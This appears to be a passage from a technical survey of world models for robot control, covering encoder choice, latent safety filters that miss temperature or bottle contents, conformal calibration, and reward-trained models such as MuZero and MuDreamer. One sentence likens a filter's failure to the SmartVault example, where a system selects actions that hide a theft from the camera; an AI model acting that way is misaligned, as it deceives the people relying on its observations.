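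Web-DINO applies DINOv2's training method to two billion web images without captions, as Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. SigLIP 2, from Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, learned from images paired with text in many languages.

The two groups differ in more than their objectives. A frame of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Cosmos reduces it to 4,096 and the SD3 VAE to 16,384, while V-JEPA 2.1 and Web-DINO produce 262,144, more than the image itself. The semantic encoders also have about ten times as many parameters and were trained on different data. Their features can also preserve appearance. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025), decoders trained on frozen features from SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 reproduced images better than an older Stable Diffusion autoencoder.

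### Measuring usefulness for control

To measure policy success, Nilaksh and colleagues ran OpenVLA inside each world model for 50 steps at a time. This policy chooses an action from an image and a written instruction, and the world model then generates the next image. The researchers gave 16 frames from each run to two vision-language models and counted the run as a success only if both classified the task as completed. They used 20 tasks, with eight runs of each.

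A probe predicts the arm's action between consecutive real frames from the frames' representations. The action recovery score is the correlation between the predicted and true actions.

Planning error is the average distance between the true actions in a recorded movement and the actions a search algorithm chooses to reproduce its outcome. The algorithm tries 400 action sequences, keeps the 50 whose outcomes, as predicted by the world model, best match the real one, and samples new sequences around them, for five rounds in all. If the world model predicts nearly the same representation for a movement of three centimetres and one of five, the search cannot distinguish them. However, the search starts from the true actions, so the error measures how far it drifts from them and is little evidence of whether it could find them unaided.

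Nilaksh and colleagues trained another probe on about 30,500 labelled recordings to tell successful attempts from failed ones, then applied it to representations generated by the world model. The results below are for their small transition model.

| Encoder | Policy success | Action recovery, one step | Planning error, four steps (lower is better) | Success classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
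| SD3 VAE | 0.169 | 0.507 | 0.612 | 71.6% |
| VA-VAE | 0.175 | 0.549 | 0.543 | 74.4% |
| Cosmos | 0.244 | 0.626 | 0.661 | 72.3% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.344 | 0.829 | 0.424 | 78.9% |
| Web-DINO | 0.212 | 0.820 | 0.474 | 78.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.325 | 0.772 | 0.523 | 82.3% |

Every semantic encoder beats every reconstruction encoder on the last three measures. SigLIP 2's lead in classification may be partly an artefact, because the probe receives the task instruction through SigLIP 2's own text encoder.

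VA-VAE's scores partly reflect its mixed training. Its planning error is close to SigLIP 2's. On the probe test of recovering four consecutive actions, it scored 0.744, compared with 0.793 for SigLIP 2 and 0.478 for the SD3 VAE. But its policy success is almost the same as the SD3 VAE's.

The two groups differ less clearly in policy success, where Web-DINO did worse than Cosmos. The semantic encoders led by 9.8 percentage points on average, but with only 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 17.7. The two judges also agreed only moderately. In one of the larger world models, one judge counted all eight attempts to pour almonds into a pot as successes, and the other counted two.

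A higher success rate does not prove that the simulation is more accurate, either. In an accurate world model, OpenVLA should fail whenever it would fail on the real arm, and Nilaksh and colleagues did not compare the simulated runs with real ones. The decoders may also have affected the success rates, because those for the semantic encoders were trained on Bridge V2, while the autoencoders kept their original, general-purpose decoders. Action recovery and planning error are stronger evidence because they involve neither judges nor decoded images.

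### Compressing the semantic representations

Nilaksh and colleagues also trained versions in which an adapter compressed the semantic representations from over 1,000 numbers per position to 96. The adapter learned mainly by reconstructing the encoder's features from the compressed version, so this is also a reconstruction objective, but for features instead of pixels.

Compression raised policy success from 0.344 to 0.362 for V-JEPA 2.1, from 0.325 to 0.331 for SigLIP 2 and from 0.212 to 0.300 for Web-DINO. But it made planning worse, with V-JEPA 2.1's four-step error rising from 0.424 to 0.548, slightly above VA-VAE's. The adapter may have lost small differences in the arm's position that account for little of the variance in the features, though Nilaksh and colleagues did not test this.

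An even narrower version of Web-DINO can be compared more fairly with Cosmos, because both have 16 numbers at each of 256 positions. Policy success was 0.256 for Web-DINO and 0.244 for Cosmos, a difference that chance could easily explain. Web-DINO still had lower planning error, 0.555 against 0.661. Much of the semantic encoders' lead in policy success could therefore come from the size of their representations, but size does not explain all of their lead in planning.

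### A larger transition model

The gap in policy success disappeared when the transition model was twice as deep and more than twice as wide. Nilaksh and colleagues did not train VA-VAE at this size. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how much the generated frames as a group differ from real ones. Action recovery is now measured on generated frames.

| Encoder | FID (lower is better) | Policy success | Planning error, one step (lower is better) | Action recovery, one step |
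|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 VAE | 5.35 | 0.350 | 0.120 | 0.510 |
| Cosmos | 9.23 | 0.406 | 0.132 | 0.617 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 6.94 | 0.350 | 0.093 | 0.797 |
| Web-DINO | 6.92 | 0.325 | 0.087 | 0.705 |
| SigLIP 2 | 7.57 | 0.356 | 0.088 | 0.705 |

Nilaksh and colleagues attribute the improvement in policy success to better images. OpenVLA receives only the decoded frames, so it does better when the transition model makes them more accurate. The blogger animajumdar similarly argues for pixels in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, because a policy that takes images as input can only be tested in a simulator that produces complete images.

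The gap in action recovery remained because the encoders are frozen. On real frames, the probe's correlation for the SD3 VAE is 0.507 whatever the size of the transition model. The larger model raised the correlation on generated frames to about that level, and an even larger one is unlikely to raise it much further.

### Why image quality picks the wrong model

The SD3 VAE reconstructs real frames much better than the other encoders, with an FID of about 0.8 compared with about 4 for V-JEPA 2.1. But when the small transition model had to predict the frames, the SD3 VAE's FID rose to 17.4, while V-JEPA 2.1's rose only to 6.8.

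One explanation, from *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026), is that reconstruction favours representations that keep different images far enough apart for the decoder to distinguish them. A generator's output often falls between those representations, where the decoder may produce something unlike any real image. Yao and colleagues found the same conflict between reconstruction and generation with photographs. Increasing a plain autoencoder's representation from 16 to 64 numbers per position improved its reconstructions, but with the same training budget the FID of newly generated images worsened from 21.2 to 45.8. Aligning the larger representation with DINOv2 lowered the FID to 29.9 and made reconstructions only slightly worse.

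A developer who chose among the six small world models by how good their individual frames look could easily choose badly. The SD3 VAE scored highest, at 0.592, on an automatic rating of image quality that does not compare frames with what really happened, but it had the lowest policy success. FID ranks V-JEPA 2.1 best at this size, but with the large transition model it ranks the SD3 VAE best. At that larger size, the SD3 VAE would be a reasonable choice for testing OpenVLA, where the two encoders tie, but a poor one for planning.

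A world model can generate sharp frames that show the wrong event. In sample runs, the models built on the SD3 VAE and Cosmos produced coherent images in which a basket or a towel was wrong for the task. Models built on semantic encoders more often kept the right objects but lost precision. For example, the one built on V-JEPA 2.1 showed a drawer opening less far than it should have. Someone using either kind of model to check whether a robot's plan is safe could miss something important.

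### Task success in physics simulators

Later experiments tested policies in physics simulators instead of using the vision-language judges. In *La-JEPA*, Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to predict future representations along with its actions. They then replaced its V-JEPA 2.1 features with those of the autoencoder from the video generator Wan2.2. On RoboTwin, a set of two-armed tasks, success fell by 13.7 points in clean scenes and from 33.1% to 4.7% in randomised scenes. On LIBERO, where the original policy succeeded 97.9% of the time, success fell by only 1.4 points, but it fell by 10.7 points on a version with altered scenes and instructions.

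*V-JEPA Policy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found that V-JEPA 2.1 beat a reconstruction encoder under the same training budget, and that its lead grew when test conditions differed from training. V-JEPA 2.1 beat DINO encoders as well, so its training on video may matter as much as the absence of a pixel loss. The policy in the RoboTwin comparison had only 100 million trainable parameters, and a larger policy might narrow the gap, as the larger transition model did for OpenVLA.

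## A robot that cannot see temperature

A camera frame shows where a robot's arm is, so an encoder that loses the arm's exact position discards information that was in its input. But a colour camera records heat only through side effects such as melting. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied robots that had to prevent dangers their cameras barely showed. One robot held a pan of wax that had to be kept from overheating, and another tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice.

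### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks each action a robot is about to take and replaces the dangerous ones, leaving the robot's ordinary policy unchanged. Engineers traditionally built filters on quantities they chose themselves, such as positions, speeds and temperatures. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one on a world model's latent state, the internal representation in which the model makes its predictions. A classifier learns from labelled examples which latent states are failures, so the filter can enforce limits that are hard to write as a formula, such as not spilling the contents of a bag.

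The wax robot used a version of Dreamer, a world model that learns largely by reconstructing images. An encoder combines the current image with a memory of earlier ones into a latent state $z$, and a dynamics network predicts the next latent state for a given action. The failure classifier assigns each state a safety margin $\ell(z)$, which is positive for safe states and negative for failures.

The margin covers only the present, and a pan that is cool enough now may be about to overheat. The filter therefore also needs a value $V(z)$, the lowest margin the robot will pass through from now on if it acts as safely as possible. Without the discount that Kim and colleagues apply to the distant future, and with predictions treated as certain, it is

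$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z'_a)\},$$

where $z'_a$ is the predicted state after action $a$. Suppose the margin is 0.6 now. Holding the pan on the hot plate leads to margins of 0.3 and then −0.2, while lifting it leads to 0.5 and then 0.7. Lifting is the better choice, and $V$ is 0.5, the lowest margin along that path.

The same calculation produces a fallback policy, which picks the safest action in every state. Before each step, the filter predicts where the ordinary policy's action would lead. If the value there is above a small threshold (0.3 in the wax trials), the robot takes that action. Otherwise it takes the fallback policy's action.

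Both $V$ and the fallback policy come from trajectories simulated inside the world model. If the latent state omits temperature, the filter may intervene at the wrong moment, and the fallback policy may take the wrong action.

### A fallback policy that stays on the hot plate

Kim and colleagues first tried a simulated vehicle that warms up on a round hot plate and cools down elsewhere. It fails if its temperature passes 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Infrared images show the temperature as brightness, but in colour images an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it leaves the plate.

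The vehicle started on the plate, cool and stationary. The filter trained on both kinds of image drove it off before it overheated, but the filter trained only on colour images kept it there. In the colour-only world model, failures appear only after the vehicle has left the plate. Maximising over actions in the formula for $V$ therefore favours staying, which guarantees overheating. The SmartVault's search for good-looking footage has the same flaw, since it can select actions that hide a theft from the camera.

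In the wax task, a robot arm could only raise or lower a pan above a hot plate. Kim and colleagues trained each world model on 180 trajectories recorded under human control. They labelled a moment as a failure when the wax's average brightness in the infrared image passed 0.75 of the maximum, which corresponds to about 72°C (the paper's first version gives 77°C). The ordinary policy held the pan on the plate, so only the filter could prevent a failure.

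With the colour-only filter, the robot left the pan on the plate in 17 of 20 trials, a failure rate of 85%. With the filter that also received infrared images, it lifted the pan every time. The 95% confidence intervals for the lifting rates are far apart despite the small number of trials: 4% to 39% without infrared and 80% to 100% with it.

Alongside the reconstruction objective, the failure labels trained the classifier and, through it, the whole world model, including the colour-only version. Adding this task-driven term to the loss was evidently not enough.

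### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim and colleagues call the wax failure an estimation gap, meaning the latent state does not show whether the situation is safe now. In a prediction gap, the latent state shows a failure once it happens, but the model cannot predict the failure from earlier latent states.

In the rice task, a colour camera easily shows rice that has already spilled, but spills are hard to predict from its images because they cannot show whether an opaque bottle is full. One world model received only colour images, and a second also received images from GelSight, a touch sensor. When the robot tilted a full bottle 50 times, the colour-only model often failed to predict the spills, and it gave many of them a lower probability than the model with touch did.

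The average scores barely showed this problem. On recorded trajectories, the colour-only model forecast 98.2% of outcomes correctly, and the model with touch 98.5%. The detailed results imply that their forecasts differed on only about 1% of samples, and that the model with touch was correct about three times as often there. Most samples were probably far from a spill or already showed one, so the average hardly reflects the moments when a filter has to decide.

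The rice model predicted the features of a DINOv3 encoder instead of reconstructing pixels, but this did not give it access to the bottle's contents.

### Measuring how much an image reveals about safety

To find such gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$. This is the amount by which seeing the observation reduces uncertainty about the label:

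$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the image, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The second quantity depends on the true probability of danger given each image, which nobody knows. A trained predictor $Q$ can stand in for it. The predictor's average logarithmic loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(Y\mid X)] = H(Y\mid X) + D,$$

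where $D$ measures how far $Q$'s probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. The loss is therefore at least as large as the remaining uncertainty, which gives a lower bound:

$$I(Y;X) \ \ge\ H(Y) - \mathbb{E}[-\log Q(Y\mid X)].$$

Dividing the bound by $H(Y)$ expresses it as a share of the uncertainty in $Y$. A share of 0 means that the predictor does no better than guessing from the overall failure rate, and a share of 1 means that the image fully determines whether a failure occurs. For $Q$, Kim and colleagues used a linear probe on the frozen image encoder and calibrated the probe's confidence on separate data.

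Accuracy can hide the difference. Suppose 10% of images are unsafe, so that $H(Y)$ is 0.469 bits. A probe that gives every image a 10% risk classifies every image as safe and is right 90% of the time, but its loss is 0.469 bits and its information share is 0. A second probe correctly gives 80% of the images zero risk and gives the rest a 50% risk, and half of those are unsafe. It is also right 90% of the time, but its loss is only 0.2 bits and its information share is 57%, so only the second probe would be useful to a filter.

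The estimates for the two heat tasks were as follows.

| Images | Wax, accuracy | Wax, information share | Vehicle, accuracy | Vehicle, information share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.870 | 0.221 | 0.864 | 0.182 |
| Infrared | 0.969 | 0.801 | 0.982 | 0.909 |
| Both | 0.979 | 0.853 | 0.981 | 0.903 |

On the wax task, colour images score only ten points below infrared on accuracy but provide barely a quarter of the information. Their accuracy of 0.870 may be no better than always answering "safe", which would score 0.90 if about 10% of samples were unsafe, as in the wax forecasting test.

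The information share is a lower bound, so a low value can also mean that the probe is weak. In the vehicle task, adding colour images to infrared lowered the estimate from 0.909 to 0.903, although extra data cannot reduce the true mutual information. The wax estimate is also rough because it comes from four test trajectories. The probe uses single images, so the estimate doesn't count any information the world model retains about how long the pan has been on the plate.

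### Infrared images during training only

Putting an infrared camera on every robot would fix the wax problem but require extra hardware. Kim and colleagues also tried using infrared only in training, so that the robot would not need the camera afterwards. Their third world model receives only colour images but has to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared images.

| Input | Reconstructed in training | Pan lifted | Wax brightness at intervention (limit 0.75) |
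|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 3 of 20 | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| Colour | Colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

The filter received the same input when deployed, but its number of lifts rose from 3 to 20. However, it intervened earlier than the filter that received infrared images, and at much more variable temperatures. A robot with this filter would often stop work that was still safe.

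A model can learn that lifting the pan cools the wax without learning when the wax needs cooling. Suppose the wax is equally likely to be at 60°C or 74°C, and the colour image looks the same either way. Holding the pan on the plate adds 4 degrees, and lifting it removes 4. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 71°C for holding and 63°C for lifting. It correctly predicts that lifting leaves the wax cooler than holding, whatever the true temperature. But the 71°C forecast is 7 degrees too high if the wax started at 60°C and 7 degrees too low if it started at 74°C, so it is a poor guide to when the wax is near the limit.

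The measurements fit this explanation. The third model's encoder had an information share of 0.15, no better than the colour-only model's 0.221, so the infrared target did not make the current temperature easier to read from an image. Kim and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement came from a better latent state or from better predictions of what actions do.

They also report that the third model's forecasts reached an F1 score of 0.943, close to the 0.986 of the model with infrared input. F1 combines the share of "safe" forecasts that were correct with the share of safe cases the model found. With 10% unsafe samples, always forecasting "safe" would score about 0.95, so the 20 successful lifts are much better evidence. (For every filter, Kim and colleagues reported the best of several saved versions.)

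Other experiments suggest that a sensor used only in training helps when the remaining sensors carry some trace of the same information. In *Imagining the Sense of Touch*, Zhang, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict touch-sensor readings from camera images, then removed the touch sensor and gave the robot the predictions instead. The robot had to sort golf balls from ping-pong balls. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 73.3% with a wrist camera, which showed some of the ball's surface. With a front camera, which hardly showed the surface, the rate rose only from 26.7% to 33.3%, or one more success in 15 trials.

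Even when the trace exists, an extra reconstruction target may not be enough. In *PIGDreamer*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared ways of using additional information during training in simulated robot tasks with safety limits. Reconstructing that information from the ordinary observations helped only marginally, and on some tasks the methods that used it did worse than a model without it. Their own method aligned the latent state computed from camera images with one computed from both the images and the additional information, and gave that information to the networks that estimate future reward and risk. It had the best results overall but took 28% longer to train than the version without extra information.

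### Calibrated caution

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues changed the filter's threshold, $\epsilon$, but not the world model. The filter blocks a sequence of actions if the predicted probability of a spill reaches $\epsilon$ at any step. They aimed to let through at most 12% of future spills, so they recorded the highest predicted probability in each of the 50 sequences that had caused a spill.

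The method, conformal prediction, needs only a ranking of the probabilities. The threshold $\epsilon$ is the sixth-lowest of the 50 probabilities. If a new spill resembles the recorded ones, its probability is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below $\epsilon$ is at most 6/51, or 11.8%. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model. The colour-only filter therefore had to stop the robot whenever it predicted a risk of 2% or more.

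With a full bottle, each filter let the robot pour in 14% of 50 trials, close to the 12% target. With an empty bottle, where tilting is harmless, the filter with touch allowed tilting in 60% of trials and the colour-only filter in 18%. Calibration made the colour-only filter safer, but it still treated full and empty bottles almost alike. A filter that ignored the camera and blocked 88% of actions at random would also meet the target.

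A fixed threshold also cannot respond if the world model becomes less accurate during use. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes adjusting the caution continuously by comparing each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation. This comparison should catch many errors, but not an error about temperature if both latent states omit it.

### What the camera lacks and what the encoder discards

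A low information share can mean that the image lacks the variable or that the encoder has dropped it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves that adding another encoder can recover only information that the observations contain.

The test used a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball to a goal. A block sits at a random place in the maze and is plainly visible in the camera images. In each of 600 pairs of scenes, only the block's position differed, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter on the planner's latent state separated none of the pairs. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training raised the share separated to 10%, while a separate encoder trained only on the labels reached 86%.

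Mootz and colleagues calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. The filter on the planner's latent state met that target overall but accepted 15.3% of the dangerous actions involving the block, so a filter can meet an average target while accepting far more of one kind of danger. It also refused 30.2% of safe actions, compared with 16.1% for the filter with the separate encoder. With that encoder, the planner reached 72% of its reachable goals, up from 39%, although the ball hit walls somewhat more often. The encoders also differed in architecture, and this is one simple environment, but the result shows that where the labels enter training can matter.

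The planner's world model learned by predicting its own embeddings and still dropped a visible danger, so this failure is not limited to reconstruction. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same failure with force on a real robot. They trained models to predict future embeddings and varied whether the models received force readings, had to predict them, or both. A linear probe then estimated the current force on new tasks. The scores are $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the average.

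| Force in the input | Force among the prediction targets | Probe's $R^2$ for current force |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | −0.28 |
| No | Yes | −0.21 |
| Yes | No | −0.16 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.88 |

An untrained network with force in its input scored 0.91. The information was therefore easy to read at the start, and training without force as a target made it unreadable. Including force among the targets kept it readable, but did not help a model that received only images and the robot's actions.

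For the rice bottle, no objective trained on the same images could recover contents that the images do not show. A better-calibrated model could at least indicate uncertainty instead of rating a spill unlikely. Touch supplies the missing information, and sometimes the robot's own movement can too. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used extra sensors during training to teach robots actions that reveal what their ordinary sensors do not yet show.

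Changing the reconstruction target partly fixed the wax failure. The filter learned to lift the pan, but not to judge how hot the wax was. Training required infrared images, though the deployed robot needed no new sensor. The colour images may still contain some temperature information, since the wax visibly melts near the limit. A separate encoder trained only on the failure labels, like the one in the maze, would show how much of that information the world model had discarded.

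## World models trained on rewards instead of images

In the maze test, an encoder trained only on safety labels kept information about the block that the planner's world model had lost. A whole world model can learn similarly, by predicting rewards instead of images. Such a model also predicts the value of each state, which is the total reward a policy can expect from that state onwards, with distant rewards usually counting for less. If it predicts rewards and values correctly for every action, it contains enough information for planning, even if the scene can't be reconstructed from it.

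### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined when a model is good enough for planning, even if it is wrong about much else. Their definition uses a calculation that looks one step ahead. In state $s$, a policy $\pi$ picks an action $A$, which brings a reward $r(s,A)$ and leads to a next state $S'$. For any function $v$ that gives each state a number, the look-ahead is

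$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,],$$

where the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of the future. Repeating this calculation from any starting $v$ eventually gives the policy's true values.

A learned model predicts its own rewards and next states, so it has its own look-ahead, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

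$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

Suppose an action brings a reward of 1 and leads to state A or state B with equal probability. If $v$ is 10 at A and 0 at B, and the discount is 0.9, the look-ahead is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. A model that always predicts a third state, C, where $v$ is 5, also gives 5.5. The model is value equivalent for this function even though C never follows the action. It is not value equivalent for a second function that is 10 at A and 0 at both B and C, because the look-ahead is then still 5.5 in the environment but 1 in the model.

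Each new policy or function can therefore rule out more models, and the full set leaves only the true one. Using fewer policies or functions allows the model to make errors that don't affect the chosen predictions. In three simple simulated tasks, Grimm and colleagues found that models trained for value equivalence produced better policies than models trained to predict the next state. The advantage was largest when the models had little capacity.

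In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) considered models that only have to give each policy its correct long-run value. They proved that if a model does this for all policies, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. Such a model can still be wrong about how the environment behaves. In a simulated grid of four rooms, one model often predicted diagonal moves, which the grid doesn't allow, but the errors cancelled out and every policy kept its correct value.

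They also proved that when no policy's value depends on some part of the state, the model can give that part any behaviour. Their example is the background of an image, but the proof applies equally to the temperature of a pan if the reward does not depend on it.

### How MuZero uses rewards and values

MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess and Atari games, learns a model of this kind. An encoder turns the current observation into a state $z^0$, and the model predicts the states $z^1$ to $z^K$ that follow the next $K$ actions. In the simplified form that Grimm and colleagues analyse, the loss from time $t$ is

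$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[ \big(V_{t+k} - v(z^k)\big)^2 + \big(r_{t+k} - \tilde r(z^k)\big)^2 \Big].$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward received $k$ steps later, and $\tilde r(z^k)$ is the model's prediction of it. The value target $V_{t+k}$ is the sum of the rewards over the following few steps and an estimate of the value after them, and $v(z^k)$ is the model's prediction of it. The real system uses a classification loss instead of squared error, and also predicts which actions its search will favour. MuZero chooses a move by searching through possible action sequences inside the model.

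No term in this loss compares a state with an image, so encoding the colour of a chessboard lowers the loss only if colour helps to predict rewards or values.

Grimm and colleagues showed that, under a mild assumption, lowering this loss also limits the model's error about values, but only for MuZero's current policy. Their guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for many more policies, so they added the value functions of MuZero's earlier policies as extra targets. This slightly improved MuZero's median score on 57 Atari games.

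### Control tasks with moving backgrounds

Researchers often compare world models on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk or swinging up a pole on a cart. Each task has a maximum score of 1,000. The usual backgrounds are plain, so a model that reconstructs images wastes little capacity on them. A harder version replaces the background with video unrelated to the task.

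*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) removed the image loss from DreamerV3, a version of the Dreamer world model. It trained the model to predict rewards, values, whether the episode would continue, and the action that had just been taken. A decoder was attached only to inspect the state, and was blocked from influencing the rest of the model. When driving videos played behind the robot, this decoder reconstructed the robot's body in front of a blur, while DreamerV3's decoder reconstructed details of the background and left out the body.

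The omission hurt performance in a task where a cup has to catch a small ball. DreamerV3 scored 28, slightly less than random actions, while MuDreamer scored 905.

Two systems from 2026 take a less drastic approach, keeping the decoder but restricting what it has to reconstruct. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) predicts which squares of an 8-by-8 grid matter, dims the rest of the image before encoding it, and reconstructs only the dimmed version. The model also has to infer the robot's action from the change between two frames, which guides its choice of squares.

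*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) splits the image into two streams. One goes to the world model, while the other helps reconstruct the rest of the image and isn't used to predict the future. The system chooses the regions for the first stream by inferring actions and by looking for features that stay similar from one frame to the next. The reconstruction loss can't influence that choice. A variant also uses reward prediction to choose the regions.

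The table gives average scores across the tasks in each study.

| System | Background | DreamerV3 | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuDreamer, 20 tasks | Plain | 740 | 785 |
| MuDreamer, 20 tasks | Driving videos | 84 | 517 |
| TaskSense, 6 tasks | Plain | 777 | 708 |
| TaskSense, 6 tasks | Random video frames | 397 | 490 |
| StarWM, 6 tasks | Plain | 826 | 794 |
| StarWM, 6 tasks | Video in order | 165 | 437 |
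| StarWM, 6 tasks | Random video frames | 247 | 472 |
| StarWM with reward, 6 tasks | Video in order | 165 | 538 |
| StarWM with reward, 6 tasks | Random video frames | 247 | 542 |

In every study, DreamerV3 loses much of its score when the background moves. The size of the improvement can't be compared between studies because they use different tasks, videos and amounts of training.

Removing the decoder doesn't guarantee robustness either. Zhang and colleagues also tested R2-Dreamer, which replaces image reconstruction with an objective that reduces redundancy between features. It averaged 574 when the background video played in order, more than either version of StarWM. When the background frames were random, it averaged 140, well below DreamerV3.

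Another test examined what the models stored. A coloured shape appeared at a random place in front of random video frames, and actions changed its colour, size and form. A probe on DreamerV3's state classified the form correctly 69% of the time. After the model had predicted 15 steps ahead without new images, accuracy fell to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. StarWM's accuracy stayed above 99%.

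DreamerV3 recorded the shape's position precisely, while StarWM discarded most of that information. Zhang and colleagues count StarWM's result as a success because the position changed at random and was useless for prediction. But a person might still care where an object is now, even if its next position is unpredictable.

### Rare rewards and passive objects

Reconstruction has an advantage when rewards are rare. Until a system first earns a reward, every reward target is zero, so it learns nothing about the scene from predicting rewards, while an image provides thousands of targets at every step. DreamerV3 scored 793 and MuDreamer 582 on a version of the pole task with sparse rewards and a plain background.

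MuDreamer's other results also depend heavily on targets besides reward. When Burchi and Timofte removed both the value and the action predictions, its average on the plain tasks fell from 785 to 505, far below DreamerV3's 740. Actions are useful targets because they are available at every step, whether or not the system receives a reward.

With moving backgrounds, DreamerV3 could not learn the sparse pole task. Neither could TD-MPC2, which learns from rewards and values without reconstructing images. Both scored about zero. Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Make the Pertinent Salient*, solved the task by reconstructing only the pixels that belong to task-relevant objects. A segmentation model, adapted with a single labelled example, picked out those pixels during training. This system averaged 521 over four runs. Reconstructing pixels was therefore useful once someone had specified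 which ones mattered.

Masks meant to specify the task-relevant parts of an image can leave some of them out. On a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, a system given perfect masks did worse than DreamerV3 did without distractions. The masks included the cheetah's body but not the ground, which may matter for predicting how its feet make contact.

Objects that the robot doesn't control directly cause a different problem. In one task, an arm has to reach a target that stays still throughout each episode. StarWM scored 391 when a continuous video played in the background, because it can infer the arm's actions without attending to the target. Using reward prediction to guide attention raised the score to 789. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can't determine from observations alone whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters for the task. A reward that depends on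 the object can supply that information.

### One value target and four hidden variables

A high score doesn't show how much of the relevant state a model has stored. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, built 64-by-64 images in which four known, slowly changing variables determined part of the image. The images also contained a distractor with much higher variance. A linear readout could recover the four variables from the image with an $R^2$ of about 0.85, so the input contained most of the information about them.

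The world model followed the design of DreamerV3 and still reconstructed the images. Vakalis added a prediction target and required the model to predict it from one part of its state, then froze the model and probed that part. This restriction was necessary because the model could otherwise predict the target from its recurrent memory and use the probed part to encode the distractor.

When the target was a single value, a weighted sum of the four variables, the probe recovered the variables with an $R^2$ of only 0.10. When the target was all four variables, $R^2$ was 0.765. When the target was a single value related to the distractor, the model stored the distractor, with an $R^2$ of 0.874, so the value target could influence the state.

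The probe recovered the weighted sum itself with an $R^2$ of 0.487. If the four variables are independent and have equal variance, recovering the sum that well explains an average of 0.487/4, or about 0.12, of each variable's variance. The figure of 0.10 is close to this, so the state contained roughly what the target required and little else about the four variables.

The two versions also differed in how they encoded and predicted the target, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the number of targets was responsible. Vakalis therefore varied that number within the same design. Let $L$ be the vector of the four variables, $\Sigma_L$ their covariance matrix, and $U$ a matrix whose columns are the weights of each target, so that the targets are $Y = U^\top L$. The supervision rank is

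$$r_{\text{sup}} = \operatorname{rank}(U^\top \Sigma_L\, U),$$

the size of the largest group of targets in which none is a weighted sum of the others.

Suppose the first two variables are 3 and 1 in one scene and 1 and 3 in another. Their sum is 4 in both, so a state that stores only the sum is the same for both scenes. Adding their difference as a second target separates the scenes, because it is 2 in one and −2 in the other. A third target equal to the first variable is half the sum plus half the difference, so it adds no information and the supervision rank stays at 2.

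When the targets had rank one, two, three or four, the model stored that many variables. Giving a single target more weight in the loss still led it to store only one variable, and shuffling the targets between examples removed the effect. The pattern was the same when the targets went through the model's value predictor, where the average $R^2$ across all four variables rose with rank from 0.11 to 0.27, 0.47 and 0.55. These counts are averages over three training runs, and in one run an extra variable came close to the threshold for counting as stored.

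A model can learn about several variables from a single-number loss if the loss adds up errors on several independent targets. Increasing the weight on one target doesn't have the same effect.

Reconstruction sometimes makes the extra targets unnecessary. In another of Vakalis's environments, the four variables were visible in every frame. A model trained only by reconstruction stored all four, as did models with one value target or a full set. The model with one target also earned at least 90% as much reward as the model with the full set in every paired run. In the first environment, the variables were also readable from the image, but the image contained a much larger distractor, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

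Models can also learn some variables through memory and motion, without a target. One model retained a cue from early in an episode, though less well as time passed. Another inferred a fixed property of its environment, comparable to friction, from how observations responded to actions. Targets therefore matter most for variables that a model wouldn't learn from the rest of its training.

The experiments used small models, artificial images and linear targets, and predicting real rewards can require more information. A robot rewarded for being near a point needs both coordinates of its own position to predict how a step left or forward will change the reward. A single reward can require a model to learn several variables when the model has to predict that reward after many different actions. The result of 0.10 shows how little a model can learn from one target, but it isn't a typical figure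 for reward-trained models.

### A statistic worth 0.3% of the loss

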